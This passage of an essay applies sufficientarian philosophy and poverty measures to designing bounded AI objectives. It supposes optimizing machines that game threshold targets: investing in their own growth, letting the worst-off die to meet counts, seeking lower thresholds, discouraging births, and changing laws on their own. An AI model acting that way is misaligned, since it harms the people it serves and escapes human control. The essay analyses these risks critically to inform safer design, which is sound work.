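A threshold target is bounded only once everybody has reached the thresholds. With tens of billions of conditions to meet, that will probably never happen. Until it does, a machine has as much reason to pursue its target hard as one with no thresholds. It also has to decide whom to help first and with what, and the thresholds alone don't settle either question.

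### When one capability costs another

The formulas based on counts or shortfalls are consistent with Nussbaum's view that a surplus in one capability can't make up for a deficit in another. But a machine that minimizes total shortfall can still worsen one deficit to reduce another. If the thresholds are 10 and a plan raises a girl's health from 4 to 7 while lowering her schooling from 8 to 6, her total shortfall drops from 8 to 7. The machine would treat that as progress, although better health can't replace the schooling she lost.

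A designer could forbid all such trades by letting the machine prefer a plan only if it is at least as good on every capability and better on at least one. This rule would rarely produce a decision. Suppose two plans differ on all ten capabilities, and each plan is equally likely to be ahead on any capability, independently of the others. The chance that one plan is ahead on all ten is 1 in 512. With two people, there are 20 levels to compare, and the chance falls to about 1 in 524,000.

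Nussbaum accepts that people sometimes have to choose between deficits, and in *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) she separates two questions that such a choice raises. The "obvious question" is what to do. The "tragic question" is whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. If none is, even the best choice wrongs somebody. She thinks the tragic question is worth facing because it helps people work out how to design a society where such choices come up less often.

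*Creating Capabilities* gives the example of poor parents in India who need their children's labour to get by and so have to choose between income and schooling. The state of Kerala made the choice less stark by introducing flexible school hours and a midday meal. An analyst who only compared the value of the wages with the value of the schooling might never have thought of changing the school hours.

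A machine could treat the tragic question as a search for a plan that brings everyone to every threshold. If no such plan exists, it could look for the cheapest change that would create one. Suppose a child has ten hours a day for work and school, her family needs her wages from six hours of work, and school takes six hours. Ten hours isn't enough for both, but a free meal worth two hours' wages would remove the conflict. Finding such changes may be the best way for a machine to use Nussbaum's idea. But the result depends on which plans the machine treats as available. If its designers assume that the school timetable is fixed, it will report some conflicts as unavoidable even though a headteacher could resolve them by changing the timetable.

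The family still has to eat, and calling the choice tragic doesn't determine how many hours the child should work tomorrow, so the machine still needs a rule for ranking bad options. The duty to change the circumstances is also open-ended. Almost any law or custom keeps somebody below a threshold, so a powerful machine with that duty would have a reason to change many of them. It would be safer for the machine to rank the options within a fixed budget, describe the conflict and propose remedies, while people decide whether to change the law or the timetable.

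The machine should also record who lost what. Officials can't tell from a total shortfall of 7 that a plan took two units of schooling from a particular girl. If that plan wronged her, somebody may owe her an apology or extra lessons later, and officials can't provide either without knowing about the loss.

### Capabilities that support or undermine others

The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit give a more practical answer to the question of what to do first. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they call a functioning fertile if having it tends to secure others, and a disadvantage corrosive if it tends to cause further disadvantages. They recommend that governments look for both. Nussbaum has adopted the distinction. Domestic violence is a clear case of a corrosive disadvantage, because it injures a woman's health and can also keep her from working, seeing friends or taking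 part in politics.

Suppose a woman has a shortfall of 3 in each of health, bodily integrity and control over her environment. A clinic would reduce her health shortfall by 2. For the same money, a refuge from her violent husband would reduce all three shortfalls by 1. Her total shortfall would be 7 with the clinic and 6 with the refuge, so a machine that minimizes total shortfall would choose the refuge, while one that handled health separately would choose the clinic.

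This reasoning works well as long as the machine estimates cause and effect accurately. It could also lead the machine to neglect capabilities that do little to improve the others. Nussbaum lists play because a decent life includes it, but a machine that ranked spending by its effects on other capabilities would probably fund play last.

A more serious problem is that a capable machine may get the highest return by investing in itself. Suppose it can spend 100 units of resources on people now or invest those units in computers and factories that grow by 10 per cent a year. After 20 years it would have about 673 units to spend. Even if it counted every year's shortfalls, it might still wait, because 673 units of help later can remove more shortfall than 100 units now. Charities face a similar choice between investing and giving, but few could make a whole population wait. A designer could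 require the machine to spend a minimum amount on people each year.

### Ten people and forty units

Scarcity also creates conflicts between people. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagines ten people who each need at least five units of a resource, such as food or medicine, to survive, but there are only 40 units. If the units are shared equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, whereas eight people survive if they get five each. Frankfurt used the case to argue that an equal distribution can be the worst one when there isn't enough for everyone.

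The case is a useful test of the formulas.

| Distribution | People with enough | Total shortfall | Squared shortfalls | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units each | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Five units each for eight people | 8 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

Only the number of people who have enough gives a machine a reason to save the eight. The total shortfall is the same whether or not it saves them, and a machine that minimized squared shortfalls or the worst shortfall would let all ten people die.

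But these shortfalls measure units of food or medicine, and a person who gets four of the five units needed to survive still dies. If a death counts as a shortfall of 1 and survival as 0, equal shares give a total shortfall of 10 and saving eight people gives a total of 2. Squaring the shortfalls doesn't change these totals, so both formulas favour saving the eight. The worst shortfall is 1 either way. This supports Sen's insistence on measuring what people can do instead of what they have. It also shows that a machine needs information about where partial help is worthless. Half a course of antibiotics may do nothing, whereas half a course of schooling usually does some good.

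A machine that surveyed only the living would record complete success once the two people had died, because all eight survivors would have five units. Letting the worst-off people die could then meet the target with the fewest resources. The first capability on Nussbaum's list is a life of normal length, so a machine that follows the list has to keep counting an early death as a shortfall for the years the person would otherwise have lived.

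Someone also has to choose the eight. A lottery would give each person an 80 per cent chance of being helped. Minimizing expected shortfall does not favour the lottery over helping the eight people who live nearest the road, so a designer who wants the lottery has to require it.

### Counting heads or measuring gaps

Counting the people who have enough gives the right answer in Frankfurt's case, and some policy work takes the same approach. *Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs* (2020), which applies sufficientarianism to the International Monetary Fund's work, holds that what ultimately matters is getting as many people as possible to the thresholds. But economists who measure poverty have objected to headcounts for half a century.

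Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, criticized researchers for thinking a lot about where to set the poverty line and very little about how to combine information about the people below it, whom they usually just counted. Sen proposed two requirements for a better index. The monotonicity axiom requires measured poverty to rise when a poor person loses income. The transfer axiom requires it to rise when a poor person's income goes to somebody richer. A headcount violates both, because a poor person who becomes poorer still counts as one poor person. The total gap between poor people's incomes and the line satisfies the first but violates the second, because it doesn't change when a very poor person gives income to a slightly less poor one who stays below the line.

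Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, put several ways of measuring poverty into one formula:

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\frac{z-y_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $z$ is the poverty line, $y_i$ is the income of poor person $i$, $q$ is the number of poor people and $n$ is the size of the whole population. The number $\alpha$ controls how much the depth of poverty matters. At 0, the formula gives the share of people who are poor. At 1, it gives the average gap as a share of the line, counting everyone above the line as zero. At 2, it squares each gap, so someone with twice the gap counts four times as much. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the poorest person matters.

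Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that their work grew out of a study of food poverty in Kenya, where the government wanted to reduce malnutrition but knew little about which households were poor or where they lived. The measures are now standard in international evaluations of poverty. One advantage is that the national figure is the population-weighted average of the regional figures, so a central planner could compare regions with a single measure.

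The same formula works for a capability if $y_i$ is a person's level and $z$ is the threshold. Suppose four people fall short of a threshold of 10 by 1, 1, 2 and 8 units, and a machine has four units to give them. It can bring the first three people up to the threshold or give all four units to the worst-off person.

| | Help the three nearest | Help the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining shortfalls | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 1, 1, 2, 4 |
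| People below the threshold | 1 | 4 |
| Total shortfall | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 64 | 22 |

A machine that minimises the number of people below the threshold helps the three people nearest it and does nothing for the person with 2. If it minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls instead, it gives that person everything. Any $\alpha$ below 1 favours the first plan, and any $\alpha$ above 1 favours the second. At exactly 1 the plans tie, but people near a threshold are often easier to find and help, so a small difference in the resources needed would usually break the tie in their favour.

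Even Sen's own index favours the same plan as counting heads. It gives the poorest of $q$ poor people a weight of $q$, the next poorest $q-1$, and so on, then adjusts the total for the size of the population. The index comes to 0.20 if the machine helps the three people nearest the line and 0.25 if it helps the worst off. Sen believed that his index satisfied the transfer axiom. But moving from the second plan to the first only takes four units from the worst-off person and gives them to people who have more, and the index falls because the number of poor people drops from four to one. So an index can be sensitive to the depth of poverty and still reward a machine for helping the people nearest the line.

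Squaring the shortfalls avoids this but isn't obviously right. The second plan raises one person from 2 to 6 and leaves four people without enough. If the threshold marks something important, such as the freedom from duress that Axelsen and Nielsen describe, there is a real case for the plan that brings three people up to it. How much more urgent it is to help the person at 2 depends on how bad life is at that level. Legislators are better placed to decide that than whoever writes the code.

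The case for judging a plan by the number of people below a threshold is much weaker when the plan harms those furthest below it. The handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a government that could raise the price of a good that slightly poor people produce and severely poor people buy. The higher price would lift some producers over the poverty line, so the number of poor people would probably fall, but the poorest people would become poorer.

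### Schools with pass-rate targets

Teachers have faced this incentive in practice. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, an American law that took effect in schools in 2002, the government judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a set standard in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. If, for example, a pupil close to passing needs 5 extra hours of teaching and one far behind needs 50, then 100 hours can produce 20 passes in the first group or 2 in the second.

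*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared the scores of Chicago pupils who took the tests after each reform with those of earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range made noteworthy gains in both subjects, but the lowest-achieving pupils did not. The required standard varied between grades and years, so Neal and Schanzenbach could also test whether the gains followed it. Their results suggest that teachers gave more attention to pupils near the standard, wherever it was set.

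The study covers one city and infers what teachers did from test scores. It is still better evidence about threshold targets than most toy models, because the same pattern appeared under two separate reforms. Unlike a machine built to maximize the pass rate, the teachers also had reasons to resist the incentive, since they knew the pupils and presumably cared about the weakest ones.

C-SAIL, a research centre that studies school standards, recommends replacing the pass rate with an index that has as many categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. Having more categories resembles having several thresholds, so a school gets some credit when a very weak pupil becomes a fairly weak one. Rewarding growth also helps the weakest pupils, but a machine that maximized growth would have a reason to keep improving the best pupils too, so its target would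 no longer be bounded.

### People no one can bring up to the threshold

An AI that gives priority to the worst off may spend everything on a person who can never reach the threshold. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this problem in 1973 against John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off group. Arrow argued that medical treatments might barely keep some people alive yet cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty.

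Suppose the health threshold is 10 and the machine has 100 units to spend. A woman with a severe illness is at level 2. Each unit spent on her raises her level by 0.01, and no treatment can take her past 5. Ten other people are at level 9, and spending one unit on any of them raises that person to the threshold.

| Goal | Her final level | The others' final level | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
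| Most people at the threshold | 2 | 10 | 90 |
| Smallest total shortfall | 2.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 2.91 | 9.93 | 0 |
| Smallest worst shortfall | 3 | 9 | 0 |

If the machine minimizes the worst shortfall, it spends all 100 units on her and none on the other ten, which is the result Arrow feared. If it instead maximizes the number of people who reach the threshold, it gives her nothing because she can't reach it, even though the machine has 90 units to spare.

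A machine that minimizes total shortfall helps the ten other people first, which seems a sensible compromise. But it then spends the remaining 90 units raising her level by less than one, because nothing else would improve its score. Squaring the shortfalls gives nearly the same result but leaves the ten others very slightly short. Most of the formulas therefore let one person use up whatever remains once everyone else has enough.

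One reply is to lower her threshold to 5, the most that she can reach. That would eventually limit the spending, but it would also reward the machine for pessimistic diagnoses, because a lower estimate of what someone can achieve makes that person's shortfall smaller. In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum rejects a separate list of capabilities for people with disabilities. She argues that societies have often blamed a person's impairment for limits that better support would have removed.

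Another option is to limit the spending without changing the threshold. The machine could stop helping someone when a unit of spending achieves less than a set minimum. A minimum of 0.05 would free the 90 units but leave this woman with nothing, so the designer would need to guarantee some care, perhaps 20 units. This is rationing, and whoever sets the guarantee has to defend it to her family. But it is more honest than lowering the threshold, because she would still be recorded as not having enough, which gives researchers a reason to look for a better treatment.

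South Africa's Constitutional Court took a similar approach to housing in *Grootboom*. Its standard would require a health plan to make reasonable provision for the woman in the example, but not to bring her to a level that no treatment can reach.

### What a consistent ranking has to look like

Economists have also studied these conflicts more abstractly, by stating principles about sufficiency as axioms and proving which rankings of distributions satisfy them all. In *Sufficientarianism* (2022), Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani gave three sets of axioms for a society where each person's well-being lies between 0 and 1. The rule that counts how many people have enough satisfies all three sets. This is the same rule under which the three people nearest the threshold were helped in the four-unit example.

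*Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) extends this approach to several goods. It uses a principle called sufficientarian judgment, which starts from a society where everybody has the same. If a change in what Alice has makes society worse, then no later change in what Bob has can make it better. Counting the people who have enough satisfies this principle. Alice's loss lowers the count only if she had enough before it. Bob had the same as she did, so he also has enough, and giving him more can't raise the count.

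A weaker version allows a change for Bob to do some good, but never enough to make society as good as it was before. Leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, then the next worst off, and so on, satisfies this weaker version. Total shortfall and squared shortfall satisfy neither version. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 8, the threshold is 10, and Alice drops to 7.9. Raising Bob to 10 more than makes up for her loss under both formulas.

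The weaker principle will appeal to anyone who thinks that one person's gain can't cancel another's loss, and Nussbaum's insistence that each person counts separately lends it some support. But of the two rules that satisfy it, counting heads would give nothing to the woman who can't reach the threshold, and leximin would give her all 100 units, leaving none for the people around her.

*Haves and Have-Nots* also shows what non-substitution requires. Suppose a person could have enough with 12 units of health and 9 of schooling, or with 9 of health and 12 of schooling, but not with 9 of each. Extra health would then make up for missing schooling. Ruling out such substitution normally means that each good has one fixed minimum, and a person has enough only by reaching all of them. In some settings the proof also needs a continuity condition. Combined with the other axioms, non-substitution leads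 to counting the people who have reached every threshold, which is the formula that ignores partial progress.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) says that using such a count as a central test of policy is bound to be controversial, and cites the philosopher Robert Huseby, who rejects it outright. A designer who agrees with Huseby can keep separate minimums for each capability but must give up at least one of the other axioms. Sufficientarian judgment is the natural one to drop, because even its weaker version prevents a large gain for one deprived person from outweighing a tiny loss to another.

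Bossert, Cato and Kamaga developed a family of rankings that do count partial progress. These first add up the shortfalls of people below the threshold, and can give larger shortfalls more weight. People above the threshold count only if two distributions tie below it. In *Thresholds, Critical Levels, and Generalized Sufficientarian Principles* (2023), the three also consider adding people to the population. Their critical level is the well-being at which an extra person makes the world neither better nor worse. They prove that if this level is constant, and the ranking gives priority to people below the threshold and satisfies a standard principle called strong Pareto, the critical level can't be lower than the threshold.

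In these rankings, adding someone who will live below the threshold always makes the world worse, even if that person would be glad to be alive. An AI that followed one of these rankings would have a reason to discourage poor people from having children. To prevent this, its designers would have to forbid it to influence births, or have it compare only plans that leave the population unchanged.

Strong Pareto conflicts with a bounded target. It implies that the world gets better whenever one person gains and nobody loses, even if that person already has far more than enough. A machine that followed a ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto would therefore still have something to improve after everyone had reached the threshold.

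## What happens above the thresholds

A capped goal gives a machine no reason to improve lives once everyone has enough, whereas a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto does. Casal's positive claim, that bringing people up to the threshold is especially important, is compatible with either approach. To justify a capped goal, a designer also needs Casal's negative claim, that inequalities above the threshold don't matter to justice, or a stronger claim.

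### Wine and chocolates for the rich

Frankfurt, as quoted in Benbaji's *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, denies that inequality matters morally once everyone has enough. Roger Crisp (2003) supports this view with a case set in Beverly Hills. Ten rich people have a well-being of 80, and 10,000 super-rich people have 90. Someone can give fine wine to either group, which would raise each recipient's well-being by 2. The rich are worse off than the super-rich, but that hardly seems a reason to favour them. Crisp attributes priority for the worse off to compassion, which an impartial observer would feel only for people who are badly off.

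This case suggests that the ten rich people have no special claim to the wine. A capped goal also requires that the wine be worthless, which the case doesn't suggest. Anyone who would give it to the super-rich because a total gain of 20,000 is larger than a gain of 20 is assuming that gains at that level still count. A capped goal with a threshold of 50 would give the same score to either gift and to throwing the wine away. Reactions to the case may also depend on its details. Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* works through three more specific versions and proposes two thresholds.

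*How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (Widerquist, 2010) discusses a second example from Crisp. A society can either relieve the pain of a few disadvantaged people or give one chocolate each to a very large number of rich people. If each chocolate has any fixed weight, enough chocolates will outweigh relieving the pain. For example, if relieving the pain counts for 10,000 and each chocolate counts for 1, then 10,001 chocolates outweigh it. Crisp finds this unreasonable and concludes that such benefits should get no weight.

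Casal rejects the negative claim, which would be especially harsh on people just above a low threshold. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007) reports her conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them. *Why not More Equality?* quotes a further objection, about taxes, from the philosopher Liam Shields. Suppose everyone in a country has enough and the government needs money for a bridge. The negative claim gives no grounds for objecting if the government takes all of the money from people just above the threshold and none from billionaires, as long as nobody falls below the threshold. A machine with a capped goal would be equally free to raise money this way, and might well do so if people with modest savings were less able to fight it in court.

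### Reasons that change at the threshold

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that our reasons for helping people change once they have enough but don't disappear. Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, defines this change more exactly as a discontinuity, at the threshold, in the rate at which the weight of our reasons changes as a person becomes better off.

A numerical example makes the definition easier to follow. Suppose one reason for helping a woman weakens as her level $x$ rises, so that its weight is $15 - x$, and another reason always has a weight of 5. The weight of the stronger reason is then

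$$\max(15 - x,\ 5)$$

At a level of 4, the weakening reason has a weight of 11 and the constant reason has a weight of 5, so the weakening reason determines what to do. The two are equal at a level of 10, and above that the constant reason determines what to do. The weight of the stronger reason therefore falls by 1 for every unit up to 10 and then stays at 5. This partly answers Arneson's charge that thresholds are arbitrary, because the threshold is the level at which the two reasons weigh the same, although somebody still has to judge how much each reason weighs.

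Shields also thinks that some reasons can be fully satisfied, such as the reason to give people the social conditions they need to form beliefs freely. Someone who has those conditions has no claim to more of them, but she may have other claims. Timmer (2021) counts a view as sufficientarian if it combines the positive claim with either the negative claim or a shift like this, so people can reject the negative claim and still keep the thresholds.

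In his book on sufficiency, Shields does not say which principle should apply above the threshold. Nussbaum's theory is also partial, because it leaves whatever is above the thresholds to other principles of justice and to people's own choices. A political theory can be partial because readers can add what they think is missing, but a machine that follows a scoring formula will treat whatever the formula omits as worthless. A designer who turned Nussbaum's list into a capped goal would therefore add a version of the negative claim, which she never made.

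So the designer has to tell the machine what to do above the thresholds. The machine could be indifferent to what happens there, stop and leave the rest to people, maximize preferences subject to the thresholds, continue with lower priority, or observe upper limits. To compare these instructions, suppose again that a machine controls 100 units of resources and needs 60 of them to meet every threshold.

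### Indifference and stopping

An indifferent machine gets the same score whatever happens to the other 40 units, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks at random among 1,000 tied plans, and only one of them leaves the 40 units alone, it will leave them alone one time in 1,000. A machine that maximizes its expected score would also give a company all 40 units if the company could reduce the chance of a single shortfall by just one in a million. The instruction removes the pressure to use up the surplus for its own sake but doesn't guarantee the surplus to anyone.

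An instruction to stop at the thresholds gives people more protection. The machine uses 60 units, and people decide what to do with the other 40 through their families, markets and governments. This instruction is closest to what Nussbaum's theory implies. It also avoids much of Casal's objection, because it limits only what one machine does and leaves citizens free to tax billionaires.

The designer still has to define what it means for the machine to stop. With billions of people, somebody will always be below a threshold, so the machine would never stop completely, but it could stop helping each person once she had enough. If someone's level hovered around 10, the machine would then repeatedly start and stop helping her. Thermostats avoid this problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Similarly, the machine could start helping someone when she fell below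 10 and stop when she reached 11, though this would use slightly more than 60 units.

This instruction puts less optimization pressure on the region above the thresholds than the other four do. But people might bring the pressure back by giving the 40 units to a second AI with orders to maximize profit, which a rule for only one AI can't prevent.

### How the floor becomes a ceiling

A designer who dislikes leaving 40 units unmanaged might tell the machine to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible while keeping everyone above the thresholds. The main goal is then unbounded, so the machine searches as hard as it would without any thresholds. It also has a reason to reduce people's capabilities to the minimum wherever using the resources elsewhere would satisfy preferences more.

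Suppose there are ten capabilities, and keeping everyone at the threshold takes 6 units of resources for each. People currently use 8 units for each capability and 20 for everything else. The machine's measure of preference satisfaction rises by 2 points for each unit used for a capability and by 3 for each unit used for anything else.

| | Units per capability | Units for everything else | Preference score |
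|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 8 | 20 | 220 |
| Machine with thresholds of 6 units | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| Machine with thresholds of 5 units | 5 | 50 | 250 |

With thresholds of 6 units, the machine cuts the units it uses for every capability by a quarter and leaves everyone with the minimum. Nobody falls below a threshold, so the machine hasn't broken its instructions. The bottom row shows that it also has an incentive to get the thresholds lowered, because each unit it no longer has to use for capabilities adds a point to its score. A machine with a capped goal has a similar incentive while people are below a threshold, but here the incentive remains after everyone has enough.

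Real preferences aren't this simple, and some capabilities would stay above the minimum. If people valued each of the first 12 units for health at 4 points, the machine would raise health to 12 units. More generally, let $V$ be the preference score, $x_j$ the amount used for capability $j$, and $y$ the amount used for everything else. In the best plan, capability $j$ must be at its minimum if

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_j} < \frac{\partial V}{\partial y}$$

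The machine reduces a capability to the minimum if one more unit of it would satisfy preferences less than one more unit elsewhere. The capabilities most at risk are therefore the ones people have learned to do without. The widows near Calcutta who seldom complained about their health would get only the minimum health care, and citizens who would pay little for the vote would get only the minimum political influence. The thresholds keep adaptive preferences from pushing anyone below the minimum, but what people get above it still depends on those preferences.

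If everyone were exactly at the thresholds, a drought that lowered all their levels by 5 per cent would put every person below every threshold at once. A designer could make the machine leave a margin by requiring each person to stay above each threshold with a probability of 99 per cent. But the machine would leave the smallest margin that met this requirement according to its forecasts, and the forecasts could be wrong.

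### Lower priority

Shields's view suggests letting the machine pursue gains above the thresholds, but at lower priority. In the strictest version, lexical priority, these gains count only when two plans do equally well for people below the thresholds. Widerquist shows that this also turns the minimum into a maximum, though for a different reason.

He relies on three empirical assumptions, for which he offers no data. First, society can give every healthy person a sufficient income. Second, illness, accidents and crime would keep some people below the threshold even if society spent everything it had on preventing them. Third, spending more would still help some of those people. All three are plausible, and the 80 billion conditions in the earlier calculation make the second hard to deny.

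Widerquist then considers lowering the speed limit by one mile per hour, which would slightly inconvenience people who have enough and prevent a few serious injuries. If trivial losses above the threshold can never outweigh a serious loss below it, the government has to keep lowering the limit until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or further reductions would harm the economy so much that they put more people below the threshold than they saved. By the same reasoning, all 40 spare units in the budget example would go to rarer and rarer diseases, and everyone else would be left with just enough.

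Widerquist thinks the chocolate example is misleading because it presents a single choice. A loss that is trivial once becomes serious when the same choice recurs, as it would for a machine running a health service. Adding a higher threshold, above which nothing matters, doesn't solve the problem. The higher threshold could become the new maximum, with all the best-off people equal at that level.

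Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, also considers lexical priority excessive, partly because it ignores how large a benefit is and how many people receive it. Shields rejects it because he doesn't believe that relieving even a tiny disadvantage is more important than every other benefit. Widerquist instead recommends giving gains above the threshold a small weight, and accepts that chocolates for the well off will then sometimes outweigh pain relief for the badly off. If gains above the threshold count for a hundredth as much as gains below it, giving one unit each to 101 comfortable people outweighs giving one unit to somebody in need.

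Giving gains above the thresholds a small weight makes a maximizer address shortfalls first, but it doesn't reduce how hard the maximizer then pursues those gains, which limits the safety benefit. Once the maximizer has done all it can about shortfalls, its remaining plans differ in score only by their gains above the thresholds. Multiplying all of those gains by 0.01 doesn't change which plan scores highest, so the maximizer searches for that plan as hard as it would if the weight were 1.

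The weight does matter if the machine also loses points for causing disruption, say 0.05 per unit. A plan that causes one unit of disruption and reduces shortfalls by 3 units scores 2.95, so the machine carries it out. A plan that causes the same disruption but gives the 3 units to people who already have enough scores 0.03 minus 0.05, or -0.02, so the machine leaves things as they are. If the plan gives those people 600 units instead, it scores 5.95 and the machine carries it out. The machine would thus pursue very large benefits above the thresholds and ignore small ones, provided its measure of disruption covers the damage people care about.

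### Upper limits on people and on machines

For Frankfurt, having "enough" means meeting a standard, not reaching a limit, so his view allows people to have more. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, by contrast, defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians have reasons to adopt such a limit. On the negative claim, it shouldn't matter how much the rich have, but a limit could still be useful as a means, for instance if large fortunes buy so much political influence that other people fall below the threshold for it.

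The political theorist Breena Holland has proposed adding capability ceilings to the capability approach. These restrict what people may do when their actions would push others below a threshold, for example by polluting their water. They do not limit how well off anyone may be. The political economist Ian Gough draws on work about consumption corridors, which have a minimum that lets everyone live a good life and a maximum that limits the use of natural and social resources. The Doughnut's outer ring sets a similar maximum for the planet as a whole.

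Upper limits restrict what a machine can do, but they don't make it search less hard. Suppose the machine that maximizes preferences may use at most 80 of the 100 units. It will use 60 to meet the thresholds and 20 for other things. This protects the last 20 units, but the machine now has a reason to look for resources that the limit doesn't cover. If the limit applied to electricity, the machine might use more water or take up more of people's time.

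A limit on total use also helps with what economists call the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues explain that when a factory becomes more efficient, people tend to produce and consume more instead of leaving the saved resources unused. If better technology reduced the resources needed to meet the thresholds from 60 units to 40, a machine without a limit would use 60 units for other things, compared with 40 for a machine limited to 80 units in total.

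A machine that enforced an upper limit on each person would have to watch what everyone owned or did, and people would have good reason to fear it. A limit on the machine's own use of electricity or money would require tracking far fewer numbers, which outsiders could check with meters and audits.

### What people would lose if the machine stopped

The most obvious objection to an AI that stops at the thresholds is that it might have done much more good. Suppose the threshold for length of life is 80 years, and the AI could give everybody 100 healthy years. If it stopped at the threshold, 8 billion people would lose 20 years each, or 160 billion years in total. Setting the threshold at "a life of normal length" wouldn't help, because what counts as normal would rise only after people had begun to live longer. People below the thresholds might lose as well, since research for the well off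 sometimes leads to treatments that later become cheap.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems in general. It compares work on AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which studied illness much more than living well. The paper argues that safety training pushes a system away from bad behaviour, such as flattery and false claims. This leaves a large, undefined "satisficing" region where the system is not unsafe but has nothing in particular to aim for. The paper calls for developers to give systems positive goals that support human flourishing, partly because such goals could guide a system in situations that no prohibition covers.

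Their region consists of ways a system can behave, whereas the region above the thresholds consists of ways people can live. A machine that is still reducing shortfalls has a positive goal, so their criticism doesn't apply to it yet. It applies once no shortfalls remain, and it resembles Armstrong's complaint that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. But a designer could also define the machine's behaviour at that point by telling it to stop, which is safer than giving it something new to maximize. The comparison with psychology doesn't change this, because studying happiness carries very different risks from letting a powerful machine maximize it.

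Pluralists reply that people agree much more about what ruins a life than about what makes one excellent. Examples from Laukkonen and colleagues support this reply. Aristotle understood flourishing as activity in accordance with virtue, Confucian traditions emphasize harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhist traditions seek freedom from craving. These ideals can conflict in practice. Laukkonen and colleagues note, for example, that economic progress and innovation might slow if very many people gave up material attachments. A machine that put all 40 spare units into one of these ideals would leave none for people who held the others.

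Laukkonen and colleagues accept much of this. They want individuals and communities to choose the goals that their systems pursue, and they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. Yet in their abstract they recommend "maximizing human flourishing", which is hard to reconcile with that warning. Their comparison with doctors and lawyers fits the warning better, because a client benefits from an expert's judgment but still makes the final decision.

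Pluralism is a good reason to let people decide how to use the surplus, but a much weaker reason to withhold help they ask for, since nearly every idea of a good life has some use for 20 more healthy years. A large system that guarantees the thresholds could therefore stop there, while other AI systems helped people with projects they had chosen themselves. For example, citizens who wanted longer lives could vote to give medical research 10 of the 40 units. This arrangement would probably preserve many of the benefits, and each of these systems would have a limited budget and a task that somebody could cancel.

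The rich would probably have better assistants, however, and could use them to gain more wealth and political influence. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms* (Deveaux, 2017) reconsiders the sufficiency view because inequality can itself do harm. Some of that harm would already count as a shortfall if the threshold for political influence depended on how much influence others had. The system that guaranteed the thresholds would then have to act again, either by giving the poor more influence or by limiting how the rich used their share of the 40 units.
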